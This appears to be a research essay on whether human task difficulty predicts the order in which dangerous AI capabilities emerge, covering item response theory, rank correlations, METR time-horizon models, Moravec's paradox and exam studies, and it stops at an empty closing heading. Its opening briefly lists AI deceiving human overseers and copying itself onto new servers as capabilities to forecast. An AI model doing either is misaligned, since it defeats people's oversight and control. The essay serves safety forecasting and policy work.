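# Does human task difficulty predict the order in which dangerous AI capabilities emerge?

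## How difficulty is measured for people and for models

A dangerous capability is an ability that could let an AI system, or a person using it, cause severe harm. Examples are breaking into computer networks, helping a novice make a biological weapon, deceiving human overseers, and autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself onto new servers and keeps itself running. These capabilities may emerge at different times. Researchers can't observe the order in advance, but they can already measure how hard the underlying tasks are for people. If tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI systems, human difficulty would help predict which capability emerges first.

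Developers and governments could use such a prediction immediately. Since September 2023, AI companies have published safety policies that rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of performance at which a capability counts as having emerged and the company commits to stronger protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve such policies, nine of them with capability thresholds. The most common threats in them are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body, describes the logic as "if-then", meaning that if a model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards or restricts the model.

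Tests and safeguards take time to build, so developers have to start before a model reaches the threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes "alert thresholds", which should be triggered while a model is still some distance below a critical level. The company also acknowledges that it cannot always anticipate which protections will suit models beyond the current frontier, and may settle the details only when a model reaches the critical level. If it knew the order in which dangerous capabilities would emerge, it would know which tests and protections to prepare first. METR (2024) asked for something similar, a continuous, evenly spaced scale of dangerous capability instead of a single pass mark. Evaluators can use such a scale to make forecasts and to see how close a laboratory is to needing a given protection.

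### Measures of human difficulty

An item here is a single question, image or task in a test. Researchers have several ways of measuring how hard an item is for people.

The most direct measure of how difficult an item is for people is the error rate, the share of people who get it wrong. This requires many people to attempt the same item, and most AI researchers, unlike exam boards, don't have that data. For longer work, the usual measure is completion time. METR timed hired programmers, who took about eight hours on one task, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. For images, researchers can use the shortest viewing time that still lets people recognise what a picture shows. Where nobody has collected answers or timings, an expert can rate each item, often just as easy, medium or hard. School grade, the level of education at which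 a student would typically be able to answer, is an even coarser measure.

These measures can rank the same two items in opposite orders. Adding up forty three-digit numbers on paper takes several minutes, and most careful adults will get it right. Naming the capital of Burkina Faso takes two seconds, but in many countries most adults cannot do it. The sum is harder by completion time, while the capital is harder by error rate. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) compared school grade, expert rating, the type of thinking required, the number of reasoning steps, and question and answer length in real test data, wherever a dataset recorded them. They found the correlations between the measures "fairly low". Price is also a poor measure of difficulty in *SWE-Lancer*, a set of real freelance programming jobs, where what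 clients paid had little to do with how hard the jobs were, according to *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios*, an essay from the group Fulcrum.

An error rate also depends on who took the test. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) compared the success rates of one demographic group with those of everyone who took the same test. The correlation was about 0.95 on ICAR, a set of public reasoning puzzles, and about 0.83 on TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science. Both figures somewhat overstate the agreement because the full sample included the group's own members. Completion times also depend on who is timed. METR records the time of a domain expert who is new to the task, while Cybench, a widely used set of security challenges, uses the time of the first team to solve each puzzle in a hacking contest.

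How hard a task is for people depends on the measure used and the group tested. Anyone who claims that human difficulty predicts AI progress has to specify both.

### Item response theory

AI difficulty is how hard an item is for a population of AI models. Models answer thousands of questions cheaply, so one could estimate it by counting how many models fail each item. But that count depends on both the item's difficulty and the models' ability. If 80% of models fail an item, it may be hard, or the models that attempted it may have been weak. *Can Transformer Language Models Predict Psychometric Properties?* (2021) points out that classical test theory has no clear way to separate the two.

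Item response theory (IRT) deals with this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the items together, from one large table of right and wrong answers. Psychologists developed it for human exams. Its common two-parameter form gives the probability that a test-taker answers an item correctly:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. When θ equals b, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so b is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of success. The item's discrimination, a, is how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test-takers.

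On an item with difficulty b = 1 and discrimination a = 1.5, a model with ability 0 succeeds with probability 1/(1 + exp(1.5)), or about 18%. A model with ability 1 succeeds half the time, and a model with ability 2 about 82% of the time. If the discrimination drops to 0.5 and the difficulty stays the same, the weakest model's success rate rises to 38% and the strongest model's falls to 62%. A correct answer is then much weaker evidence of a model's ability.

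The Rasch model, the simplest version of IRT, gives every item the same discrimination, *a*. If every language model has answered every item, it ranks items by the number of models that failed them. Researchers disagree about whether this simplification is safe. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted IRT to results from up to 192 language models on eight benchmarks (standard sets of test items) of safe behaviour. They found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and they rejected the Rasch assumption for all eight. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tried more complex IRT models on exam-style questions but chose the Rasch model. A four-parameter version had placed questions that no language model could answer in the middle of the difficulty scale.

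The choice can affect the predicted order. Suppose one task has b = 1 and a = 0.5, and another has b = 1.5 and a = 2. As models improve, they reach a 50% success rate on the first task earlier, at ability 1 rather than 1.5, but they reach 80% on the second task earlier, at about 2.2 rather than 3.8. Which capability emerges first therefore depends on the success rate that counts as emergence. This reversal cannot happen under the Rasch model.

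Fitting the model means finding the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the observed answers most probable. The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) gave it a unit by comparing the fitted difficulties of METR's tasks with the times people needed for them, and found that an increase of 1 in b corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time.

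IRT can't reliably estimate the difficulty of an item that every model fails. The results show only that the item's difficulty exceeds the models' ability, and the estimate drifts towards infinity. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items on which all models gave the same result, and Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench challenges that no model had solved. Any test of a capability that no AI system yet has will contain at least some items that every model fails. The capability's difficulty for AI therefore can't be estimated in advance, which is why forecasters want to use human difficulty as a substitute.

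Difficulty estimates also depend on whose answers are used to produce them. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, fitted IRT separately to answers from people and from neural networks on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The sentence pair that was easiest for one type of network was among the hardest for people. Kordi and colleagues had more than 4,000 language models for each of their main datasets, and they got almost exactly the same difficulty ranking when they refitted the estimates on a random quarter of the models. This suggests that the ranking depends little on which current models are sampled. It is weaker evidence that the ranking will hold for future models, because a random quarter of today's models resembles the other three quarters far more than it resembles the models of a few years from now.

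### From rank correlation to order

Human difficulty may be measured in minutes and AI difficulty in IRT units, so comparing the numbers directly makes little sense. A rank correlation instead measures how well the two orderings of tasks agree, from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical).

Two measures of rank correlation are in common use. Spearman's rho replaces each value with its rank and computes an ordinary correlation between the ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that both orderings place in the same order, minus the share that they place in opposite orders. Suppose people rank four tasks from easiest to hardest as A, B, C, D, and the ranking for models is A, C, B, D. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one (B and C), so tau is 4/6, or 0.67. Spearman's rho for the same data is 0.8.

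Tau is useful because it converts directly into a forecast. If there are no ties, the shares of agreeing and disagreeing pairs add up to one, so the chance that human difficulty ranks a randomly chosen pair correctly is (1 + tau)/2. A tau of 0.25 means that about 62% of pairs are in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. A tau of 0.5 means 75%, and 0.8 means 90%.

Most studies of AI difficulty report rho, which is usually higher than tau on the same data. If the two measures being compared jointly follow a normal distribution, a rho of 0.3 corresponds to a tau of about 0.2, which means that both measures put about 60% of pairs in the same order. School grades and three-point ratings give hundreds of items the same score, so human difficulty can't be used to predict the order of items with the same score.

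Five dangerous capabilities form ten pairs. At a tau of 0.8, 90% of pairs are in the right order, so we should expect about one of the ten to be in the wrong order. At a tau of 0.5, we should expect two or three. These rates are averages over all pairs. Pairs far apart in human difficulty will be ordered correctly more often than average and pairs close together less often, so the forecast is weakest for dangerous capabilities of similar human difficulty, even when the overall correlation is high.

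### Why a measured correlation can mislead

Several features of a test can make a measured correlation lower than the true one. The most obvious is the ceiling effect. If every model solves both the two-digit and the three-digit sums in a test, the results don't show which were harder. Items that every model fails cause the same problem.

A narrow range of difficulty also lowers the measured correlation between human and AI difficulty. Similarly, height predicts success at basketball quite well in the general population but much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall. If the correlation is 0.8 over a wide range of tasks, and a test covers only a third of that spread in human difficulty, the standard correction formula gives an expected correlation of about 0.41.

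In Kordi and colleagues' data, the number of reasoning steps correlated with AI difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but at −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Their MATH sample held only problems from the hardest of the dataset's five levels, so the spread in human difficulty may have been too small to show a correlation. This cannot be the whole explanation, because answer length correlated with AI difficulty at 0.56 in the same MATH sample, the highest correlation in the study.

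The remaining cause is noise in the human data. Its effect depends on reliability, which is roughly the correlation between two measurements of the same items. The expected observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If human difficulty has a reliability of 0.6 and AI difficulty 0.95, a true correlation of 0.8 shows up as about 0.6. With thousands of models, noise in the AI data is rarely the problem, but a human completion time may come from a handful of people. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, which analyzes why some of METR's tasks are unexpectedly hard for AI, warns that such results are sensitive to imperfect timings and to who counts as an expert.

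A weak correlation, then, may reflect a poor test of a strong relation. It is just as easy to read too much into a high correlation, because a set of tasks that runs from two seconds to ten hours will produce one almost regardless of whether models reliably succeed at four-hour tasks before six-hour ones. Liu and colleagues found that AI difficulty accounted for 81% of the variation in (logarithmic) human time across METR's tasks, which span roughly that range. When they applied the same conversion to Cybench, excluding the challenges that no model had solved, the figure was 45%. The comparison is not clean, because they had fitted the conversion to METR's tasks. Still, it is a reason to check how wide a range of tasks was used for any reported correlation.

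### Four links in a prediction of order

Inferring that a capability will emerge later in models because the task is hard for people takes four steps, and a failure at any one invalidates the prediction.

1. Someone can measure the human difficulty of the relevant tasks.
2. Human difficulty tracks AI difficulty within a domain, such as hacking.
3. It also does so across domains, so that one can compare a hacking task with a biology task.
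4. The dangerous capability breaks down into tasks, with a capability threshold that says when it has emerged.

Fulcrum's essay reports that long software tasks are becoming hard to time because few programmers will now do them without AI help. Evaluators also cannot ethically time a volunteer building a weapon, so for dangerous tasks they have to use harmless stand-ins or expert estimates.

Most of the available evidence concerns agreement within a domain, which doesn't establish agreement across domains. Suppose AI systems find any biology task as hard as a hacking task that takes people eight times as long. Human time could still rank the tasks within each domain perfectly. But AI systems would master a sixteen-hour hacking task before a four-hour biology task, because the biology task is as hard for them as a thirty-two-hour hacking task. This eightfold gap is a domain offset, the amount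 by which a whole domain is harder or easier for AI than expected from human difficulty.

There is reason to expect offsets between domains. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that capabilities emerge unevenly, with hacking ahead because it takes place entirely online and because training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding. A strong general factor, a single underlying ability that explains why scores on different tests rise and fall together, would make different domains improve together. It would not remove the offset, because two domains can improve at the same pace while one stays permanently behind the other.

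This method is hard to apply to safety policies because their thresholds describe broad capabilities, which evaluators must first break down into tasks. One threshold, which METR quotes from the AI company Anthropic, is the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to obtain and deploy weapons of mass destruction. No single task corresponds to this ability, and it has no completion time. Evaluators have to decide which steps such a project involves and how much help at each step counts as significant. If every step is necessary, the capability emerges only when AI can help enough with the step that is hardest for it, so an average over all the steps would predict too early a date. METR (2024) listed uncertainty about which capabilities a harmful activity requires among the main obstacles to designing tests for these thresholds.

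Where the threshold is set can by itself determine which capability emerges first. OpenAI's policy, as quoted by METR, has two levels for biology: helping a novice make a known threat, and enabling an expert to develop a new and highly dangerous one. Models could well reach the first before a given level of hacking ability and the second long after it, so we can't say whether "biology" or "hacking" emerges first without specifying the levels. Deception is also harder to place in the order because its appearance depends partly on propensity, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it is able to do.

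## Reasons to expect human and AI difficulty to agree or to differ

Some general arguments imply that human difficulty closely matches AI difficulty, and others imply that tasks harder for humans are easier for AI, but only measurement can settle the question.

### Longer tasks give more chances to fail

A long task usually has more steps than a short one, and a human or an AI can make a mistake at any step. If one uncorrected mistake ruins the result, longer tasks will be harder for both. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) turned this idea into an exact model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, using METR's data on AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to work through a task on their own.

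Suppose an agent runs the same risk of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task, however many minutes have already gone by. Let S(t) be its chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes. A task of length a + b is then a task of length a followed by one of length b, and the agent has to succeed at both:

S(a + b) = S(a) × S(b)

The only success rates that fall smoothly with length and obey this rule are exponentials, S(t) = exp(−λt), where λ (lambda) is the failure rate per human minute. Now let T50 be the agent's 50% time horizon, the human completion time of tasks that it completes half the time. Setting S(T50) = 1/2 gives λ = ln 2 / T50, and therefore:

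S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

T50 works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a one-hour T50 completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. Solving 2^(−t/T50) = 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of T50 × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32 × T50. This agent therefore has an 80% horizon of 19 minutes and, by the same method, a 99% horizon of 52 seconds.

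The ratio of 0.32 should be the same for every agent, so it can be checked against METR's data. METR's best agent at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered the difference from 0.32 to be within the margin of error. The exponential curve also fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one free parameter instead of two.

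If an agent has the same failure rate per minute of human time on every task in a domain, human time ranks those tasks perfectly by how likely the agent is to fail them. But the rate may differ between domains, so even if Ord's model held exactly within each domain, we couldn't use it to predict whether dangerous capabilities would emerge first in hacking or in biology.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes the same argument with task length measured in steps instead of minutes. If each step fails independently with a small probability ε, the number of steps an agent can complete at a fixed success rate is roughly proportional to 1/ε. An agent that fails 1% of steps has an even chance of finishing 69 in a row, and one that fails 0.5% has an even chance of finishing 138. A small gain in reliability can therefore allow an agent to complete much longer tasks.

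All this applies only to tasks whose parts depend on one another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could solve them in parallel. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem.

### Later tests of the constant failure rate

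Ord noticed from the start that the human results did not fit a constant failure rate. The people METR timed succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so at a constant rate they should have succeeded at about 0.4% of twelve-hour tasks. They succeeded at more than 20%. People may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes, or the figures may simply mix stronger and weaker workers.

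Gus Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, to the data for AI agents. Its formula is S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and k describes how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if k = 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the most advanced ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 0.15 times the 50% horizon.

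Recent agents do have low ratios. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a ratio of 0.1. But METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives two reasons why the measured ratio may be too low. First, METR reads both horizons off a single fitted curve, and a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve. When METR counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Second, errors in the human times push the 80% horizon down, and about one in five individual timings is off by more than a factor of three.

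The failure rate may also only appear to fall because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the other half. Its failure rate is constant within every task, but the longer the tasks, the larger the share of its successes that comes from the easier half. It completes 45% of one-hour tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks, whereas a single constant rate that matched the one-hour result would give 20% for two-hour tasks. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like Hamilton's can't rule out a constant or even a rising failure rate within each task.

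Zhao used repeated attempts to separate these possibilities. If the failure rate is constant within each task, succeeding twice at the same task is as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long. If the rate falls as the task goes on, two successes are as likely as one success at a task more than twice as long. If it rises, the matching task is less than twice as long. Zhao found no evidence of a falling rate in METR's data. For the five strongest agents in METR's older release, attempts made in different batches suggested a rising rate. In the newer release, that result disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks on which METR had timed people. The method also assumes that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones, which the data can't confirm. If that assumption is wrong, the apparent rise may only mean that AI difficulty grows faster than human time.

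Experiments that lengthen one task avoid this problem. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the knowledge and the plan for a long task, so the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy per step still fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their context contained earlier ones. Larger models had the same weakness, though letting models reason before answering reduced it. Failures at different steps are therefore not independent, although the simple derivation assumes they are.

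Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* explains METR's curves without assuming that the risk of failure accumulates over a task. A longer task is more likely to contain one especially hard part, and Hilton's model treats the difficulty of that part as the difficulty of the whole task. The success rate on a task of length t is then T50/(T50 + t), where T50 is the 50% horizon. This puts the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon, almost exactly the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ord replied that the constant failure rate was a first approximation and that better models would probably replace it. With a constant failure rate, a long series of easy steps can be as great an obstacle to a dangerous capability as a few hard ones. In Hilton's model, a single step that AI can't do keeps the capability out of reach, even if people do that step quickly.

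Tasks that take people about equally long can differ widely in how hard they are for AI. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an even chance of success, six attempts at a task would all end the same way for only about one task in thirty. Most of the variation must therefore come from lasting differences between tasks that human time doesn't capture. AI difficulty also doesn't rise steadily with human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found it almost flat between two and thirty minutes. Task length therefore gives good reason to expect AI to manage ten-hour tasks later than ten-minute ones, but very little reason to expect it to manage a three-hour task later than a two-hour one.

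### Models learn from what people write

Human and AI difficulty may also agree on questions of knowledge, because students and models both get plenty of practice with the basics and little with advanced material. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and far more of that text covers introductory chemistry than any one specialist field of chemistry. Within a subject, models should therefore tend to get wrong the same questions that most people get wrong.

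However, how often something appears in text is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for people. People rarely write down that a cup slides off a tilted tray, because children learn it by watching. Many adults don't know the capital of Burkina Faso, yet it appears in many documents. Models also train on far more text than any person reads, so even a rare topic can appear often enough for a model to learn it. As models train on more of what people have written, this source of agreement between human and AI difficulty should weaken for facts but last longer for skills that people rarely write about in detail.

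### Moravec's paradox

The best-known claim about AI difficulty is that it is the reverse of human difficulty. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec gave an evolutionary explanation, which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). He argued that the parts of the brain that handle the senses and movement have evolved over about a billion years, while abstract thought, which he called "the thinnest veneer of human thought", may be less than 100,000 years old. People have not yet mastered abstract thought, so it seems harder than it is.

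In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Ege Erdil (2024) restated this in terms of information. Erdil estimates that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes, while recording the strength of every connection in a brain would take about 100 terabytes. The genes therefore can't fully specify a skill such as vision. Evolution could only improve the brain's layout and how it learns, and each person has to learn the rest. Today's AI systems already match or exceed the brain in computing power and train on much more data. Erdil concludes that where people still do better, the brain must have better learning algorithms.

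Those algorithms should be best for skills that are both old and valuable for survival. Communication, for example, is old, but Erdil argues that it gave an animal little advantage when the rest of its species was bad at it, so selection for better communication was weak until human culture began to develop.

This account also explains why people misjudge difficulty. Almost everyone sees and walks well, while ability in chess or mathematics varies enormously, and people tend to call a task hard when the best performers far outdo the rest. Erdil predicts that the wider the gap between typical and top performers after equal training, the earlier AI should take over the task. Erdil therefore expects AI to take over abstract mathematics and science, software engineering, writing, digital art and parts of management before car repair, plumbing and surgery. By the same rule, AI should be able to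 hack before it can do the manual laboratory work needed to make a biological weapon.

The rule's predictions depend on how broadly a task is defined. A reader of Erdil's essay pointed out that people vary little in walking ability but a great deal in gymnastics, though both are forms of movement. The rule is also little help in ordering most pairs of dangerous capabilities. Finding software flaws and designing proteins are both very recent skills in evolutionary terms, so their age gives no reason to expect either one first.

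Erdil describes brains and artificial neural networks as working on similar principles and thinks human and AI difficulty are related, but expects natural selection to obscure the correlation.

A calculator is a clearer case of human and machine difficulty being unrelated. With the method taught in school, multiplying two six-digit numbers takes 36 single-digit multiplications, while multiplying a twelve-digit number by a two-digit one takes 24, so the first problem is more work for a person. But a calculator with a twelve-digit display is limited only by the length of the result, so it solves the first problem instantly and fails on the second, whose result has at least thirteen digits.

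Unlike calculators, language models learned arithmetic from human examples. But an AI agent can write and run programs, so any step that ordinary software can perform has the same pattern of difficulty for the agent as for a calculator. The time a task takes people is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty for AI if the task is long only because people compute slowly, though it should be a better guide if the task is long because each step requires a new decision.

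### Was the paradox ever tested?

Narayanan argues that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox and that it can't predict which problems AI will find easy. To test it, researchers would have to measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plot the results. The result would depend on which tasks they chose, and AI researchers mostly discuss tasks that are hard for one and easy for the other. Examples are football, an attractive research problem because people find it easy and AI doesn't, and web search, a valuable product because computers do easily what people find hard. Few people discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices.

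This effect can make a positive correlation look negative. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 40 are easy for both people and AI, 40 are hard for both, 10 are easy only for people and 10 are easy only for AI. The correlation between human and AI difficulty is 0.6. If researchers discuss every mismatch but only one in ten of the other tasks, they discuss 28 tasks, and the correlation among those is −0.43. *Moravec's Paradox comes from the availability heuristic* similarly argues that people remember surprising cases and forget the ones that match their expectations.

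Narayanan's argument removes the evidence that AI difficulty reverses human difficulty, but it doesn't show that the two agree. Nobody has a list of all possible tasks to sample from. Test designers also select their items, because they have little use for ones that every model or no model solves. A positive correlation in their tests could therefore be as unrepresentative as Moravec's examples.

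Narayanan also points to computer vision, once a standard example of the paradox, where performance rose sharply around 2012 and 2013. Anyone who had inferred from the paradox that vision would stay hard for computers was wrong. The rise is weaker evidence against a claim about the order in which capabilities emerge, because vision still came decades after arithmetic, even though people find vision far easier. Erdil notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but matched people at outlining objects in photographs only in the 2010s.

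### Does AI have anything like an IQ?

Gabriel Alfour, who works on AI safety, argued in 2023 that AI ability does not rise along a single scale. People who expect warning signs before a catastrophe often assume that it does, with moderately dangerous capabilities appearing before extremely dangerous ones. In people, results on very different mental tests are correlated, so a few results help predict how well a person will learn other things. Alfour saw nothing comparable in AI. An AI at the "level of a dog" should be able to follow simple orders but not talk, whereas the language models of 2023 wrote fluent essays but did not consistently follow simple orders.

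Alfour's main evidence was that computers had mastered chess and logic, and then art and language, without becoming generally intelligent. Researchers had once regarded chess and logic as the height of human thought, and later art and language. The order was just as strange within a single field, where image generators produced near-photographic pictures of hands with too many fingers. Alfour concluded that AI capabilities had always come in the wrong order, and that passing an exam designed for people doesn't show that a model has the other abilities we would expect in a person who passed it.

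Critics replied that Alfour had asked too much of a general scale. Such a scale requires only that models which are better at some tasks also tend to be better at others, not that AI develops in the same order as a child or an animal. Factor analyses of language models do find a strong general factor. That factor would make many abilities improve at once, whether or not anyone expected them, so it is consistent with Alfour's example of researchers who were surprised to find abilities in GPT-3 that GPT-2 had lacked.

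One critic accepted that abilities rise together but agreed with Alfour that this doesn't predict the order in which new ones emerge. Part of the reason is that if every existing model scores zero on a test of autonomous replication, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything. Researchers can learn from existing models that a better model will probably be better at most things, but not how much it must improve before it can replicate itself.

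A strong general factor would also make warning signs less reliable. If dangerous skills improve together, they may cross their thresholds at nearly the same time, leaving little chance to observe a milder one by itself. Predicting their order from human difficulty would then be less useful too, because knowing which capability comes first helps less when the gap between them is short.

### Explanations based on training

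How developers train a model may explain its uneven abilities better than evolution or a single scale does. The simplest such explanation is the amount of available data. Erdil expects AI to take over a task earlier if developers can train on many more examples than a person sees in a lifetime, and cites software engineering as an example because programmers have published huge amounts of code. If training in one domain transfers poorly to others, training on programming will do little to improve a model's abilities in laboratory biology, and each domain will need its own data.

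How difficult a task is for AI may also depend on whether a computer can check the answer. Narayanan suggests that AI became good at chess because a program can play millions of games and learn the result of each one immediately, whereas it can't write millions of legal arguments and learn as quickly and accurately which ones are good. Narayanan also suggests in the same essay that a lack of knowledge about the world may limit AI in medicine, just as it limits doctors. This would be a reason for human and AI difficulty to agree, because neither people nor machines can work out by reasoning alone results that nobody has yet observed.

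Automatic checking matters mainly because of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Developers can do this on a huge scale when software assigns the rewards. Ord noted that METR could score all its tasks automatically, and that this training works best on such tasks, so METR's results may overstate how well AI performs on less tidy work.

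*METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Developers can multiply the computing used for reinforcement learning quickly while its share is small, but later they can increase it only as fast as the budget itself grows. METR's tasks are not well suited to checking this prediction, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

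These explanations lead to different expectations, which later results can support or contradict:

| Explanation | What AI should master first | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| More chances to fail | Tasks that take people less time | In one domain, success at long tasks and failure at much shorter ones |
| Learning from human text | Material that people study early and write about often | Questions on rare topics that are no harder for models than common ones |
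| Evolution | Recent skills with a wide gap between typical and top performers | Skilled manual work before abstract reasoning |
| Available data | Tasks with many recorded examples | Equal success at common and rare types of task with the same human time |
| Automatic checking | Tasks whose results software can verify | Equal progress where only experts can judge the result |
| Reinforcement learning | Domains where developers use this training most | Equal gains in domains where they hardly use it |

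AI progress in programming is consistent with most of these explanations, so it can't show which of them is right. Programming is a recent skill with a wide gap between typical and top performers. It also has plenty of public examples, software can check much of the work, and developers use reinforcement learning on it heavily. Tasks with only some of these properties would be more informative. For example, AI can learn from a huge number of existing novels, but no program can reliably judge a new one. A newly invented language for formal proofs would come with almost no examples, though a computer could check every line. AI should do better at writing the novel if data matters most, and better at writing the proof if checking matters most.

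## Exam questions answered by students and by language models

Exam questions are the easiest way to check whether what is hard for people is also hard for AI. Exam boards try out questions on hundreds of students, so they know how many get each one wrong, and a language model can answer a whole exam in minutes. Studies mostly find positive but weak correlations between human and model difficulty, usually below 0.6. The correlations are weak partly because people and models find different questions hard, and partly because of poor measurement.

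### Early comparisons

In an early comparison from 2018, John Lalor and colleagues applied IRT to people's answers on two language tests and then gave the same items to neural networks. The networks were less likely to solve items that people found hard, and as their training data grew, they learned easy items sooner than hard ones.

In *Can Transformer Language Models Predict Psychometric Properties?*, Laverghetta and colleagues compared 27 people, hired online, with 240 language models on a test of seven language skills, with 15 items for each skill. For each item, they had to decide whether a second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. For the 183 models that used the transformer design, as today's language models do, Spearman's rho between human and AI difficulty was 0.93 on logical connectives such as "not", 0.79 on world knowledge and 0.57 on quantifiers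 such as "all". It was −0.28 on words with a negative prefix, but people got over 90% of those items right, which left little variation in human difficulty to predict.

These figures are imprecise. With 15 items, a measured correlation of 0.57 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8. Laverghetta and colleagues also picked the seven skills on which training improved the models most, so they left out skills that the models couldn't learn.

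In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked for a level of human difficulty below which models make no mistakes. They tested models on sums, anagrams, geography and science questions, and tasks that involve rearranging information. Models did better on items that people find easier, but they made errors at every level. Human difficulty can therefore predict, on average, which items models get wrong more often, even when there is no level at which models are fully reliable.

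### Do models fail where students fail?

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used four sets of questions with difficulty data from real students. One set had 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, each answered by more than 300 medical students. Another had 793 reading questions from Cambridge exams for learners of English. The other two came from the SAT, the American college admission test, with 1,338 questions on reading and writing and 1,385 on maths. The SAT data only label each question easy, medium or hard.

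The researchers gave all the questions to 21 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-5, and used the Rasch model to estimate how hard each question was for AI. The rank correlation between AI difficulty and student difficulty was 0.13 in medicine, 0.31 on the Cambridge questions, 0.30 on SAT reading and writing, and 0.39 on SAT maths. At a correlation of 0.13, student difficulty correctly predicts which of two questions is harder for AI roughly 55% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

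Li, Chen and colleagues attribute the result in medicine to a ceiling effect, because at least 19 of the 21 models solved 76% of the medical questions. Noise in the student data can't explain the result, because with 300 students per question, the measured error rate is usually within a few percentage points of the true one.

The ceiling effect is real, but the reported figures suggest that it isn't the main reason for the weak agreement between student and AI difficulty. If AI difficulty followed student difficulty perfectly, the 24% of medical questions that three or more models failed would all be in the third that students found hardest, and nearly all models would solve only about a quarter of that third. If the two were unrelated, nearly all models would solve 76% of it, the same share as in the whole exam. The actual figure was 70%. In SAT maths, the figure would be 0% with perfect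 agreement and 55% with no relation, and it was actually 32%. Student difficulty therefore predicted AI difficulty to some extent in maths but very little in medicine. Chance errors by weak models may still hide some agreement, since three such errors are enough to remove a question from the group that nearly all models solved.

A likely explanation is that medical questions depend more on recall, and a model may know about a rare disease or drug that few students remember. A maths question can be hard because it needs several correct steps, which is difficult for both students and models.

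Almost all the mismatches were questions that were harder for students than for models. Among the third of questions that students found easiest, the share that most models failed was between 0% and 1.3%, depending on the exam. Every exam had many questions that students found hard but nearly all models solved. If dangerous tasks follow the same pattern, forecasts based on human difficulty will more often date a capability too late than too early.

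### Can models estimate what students find hard?

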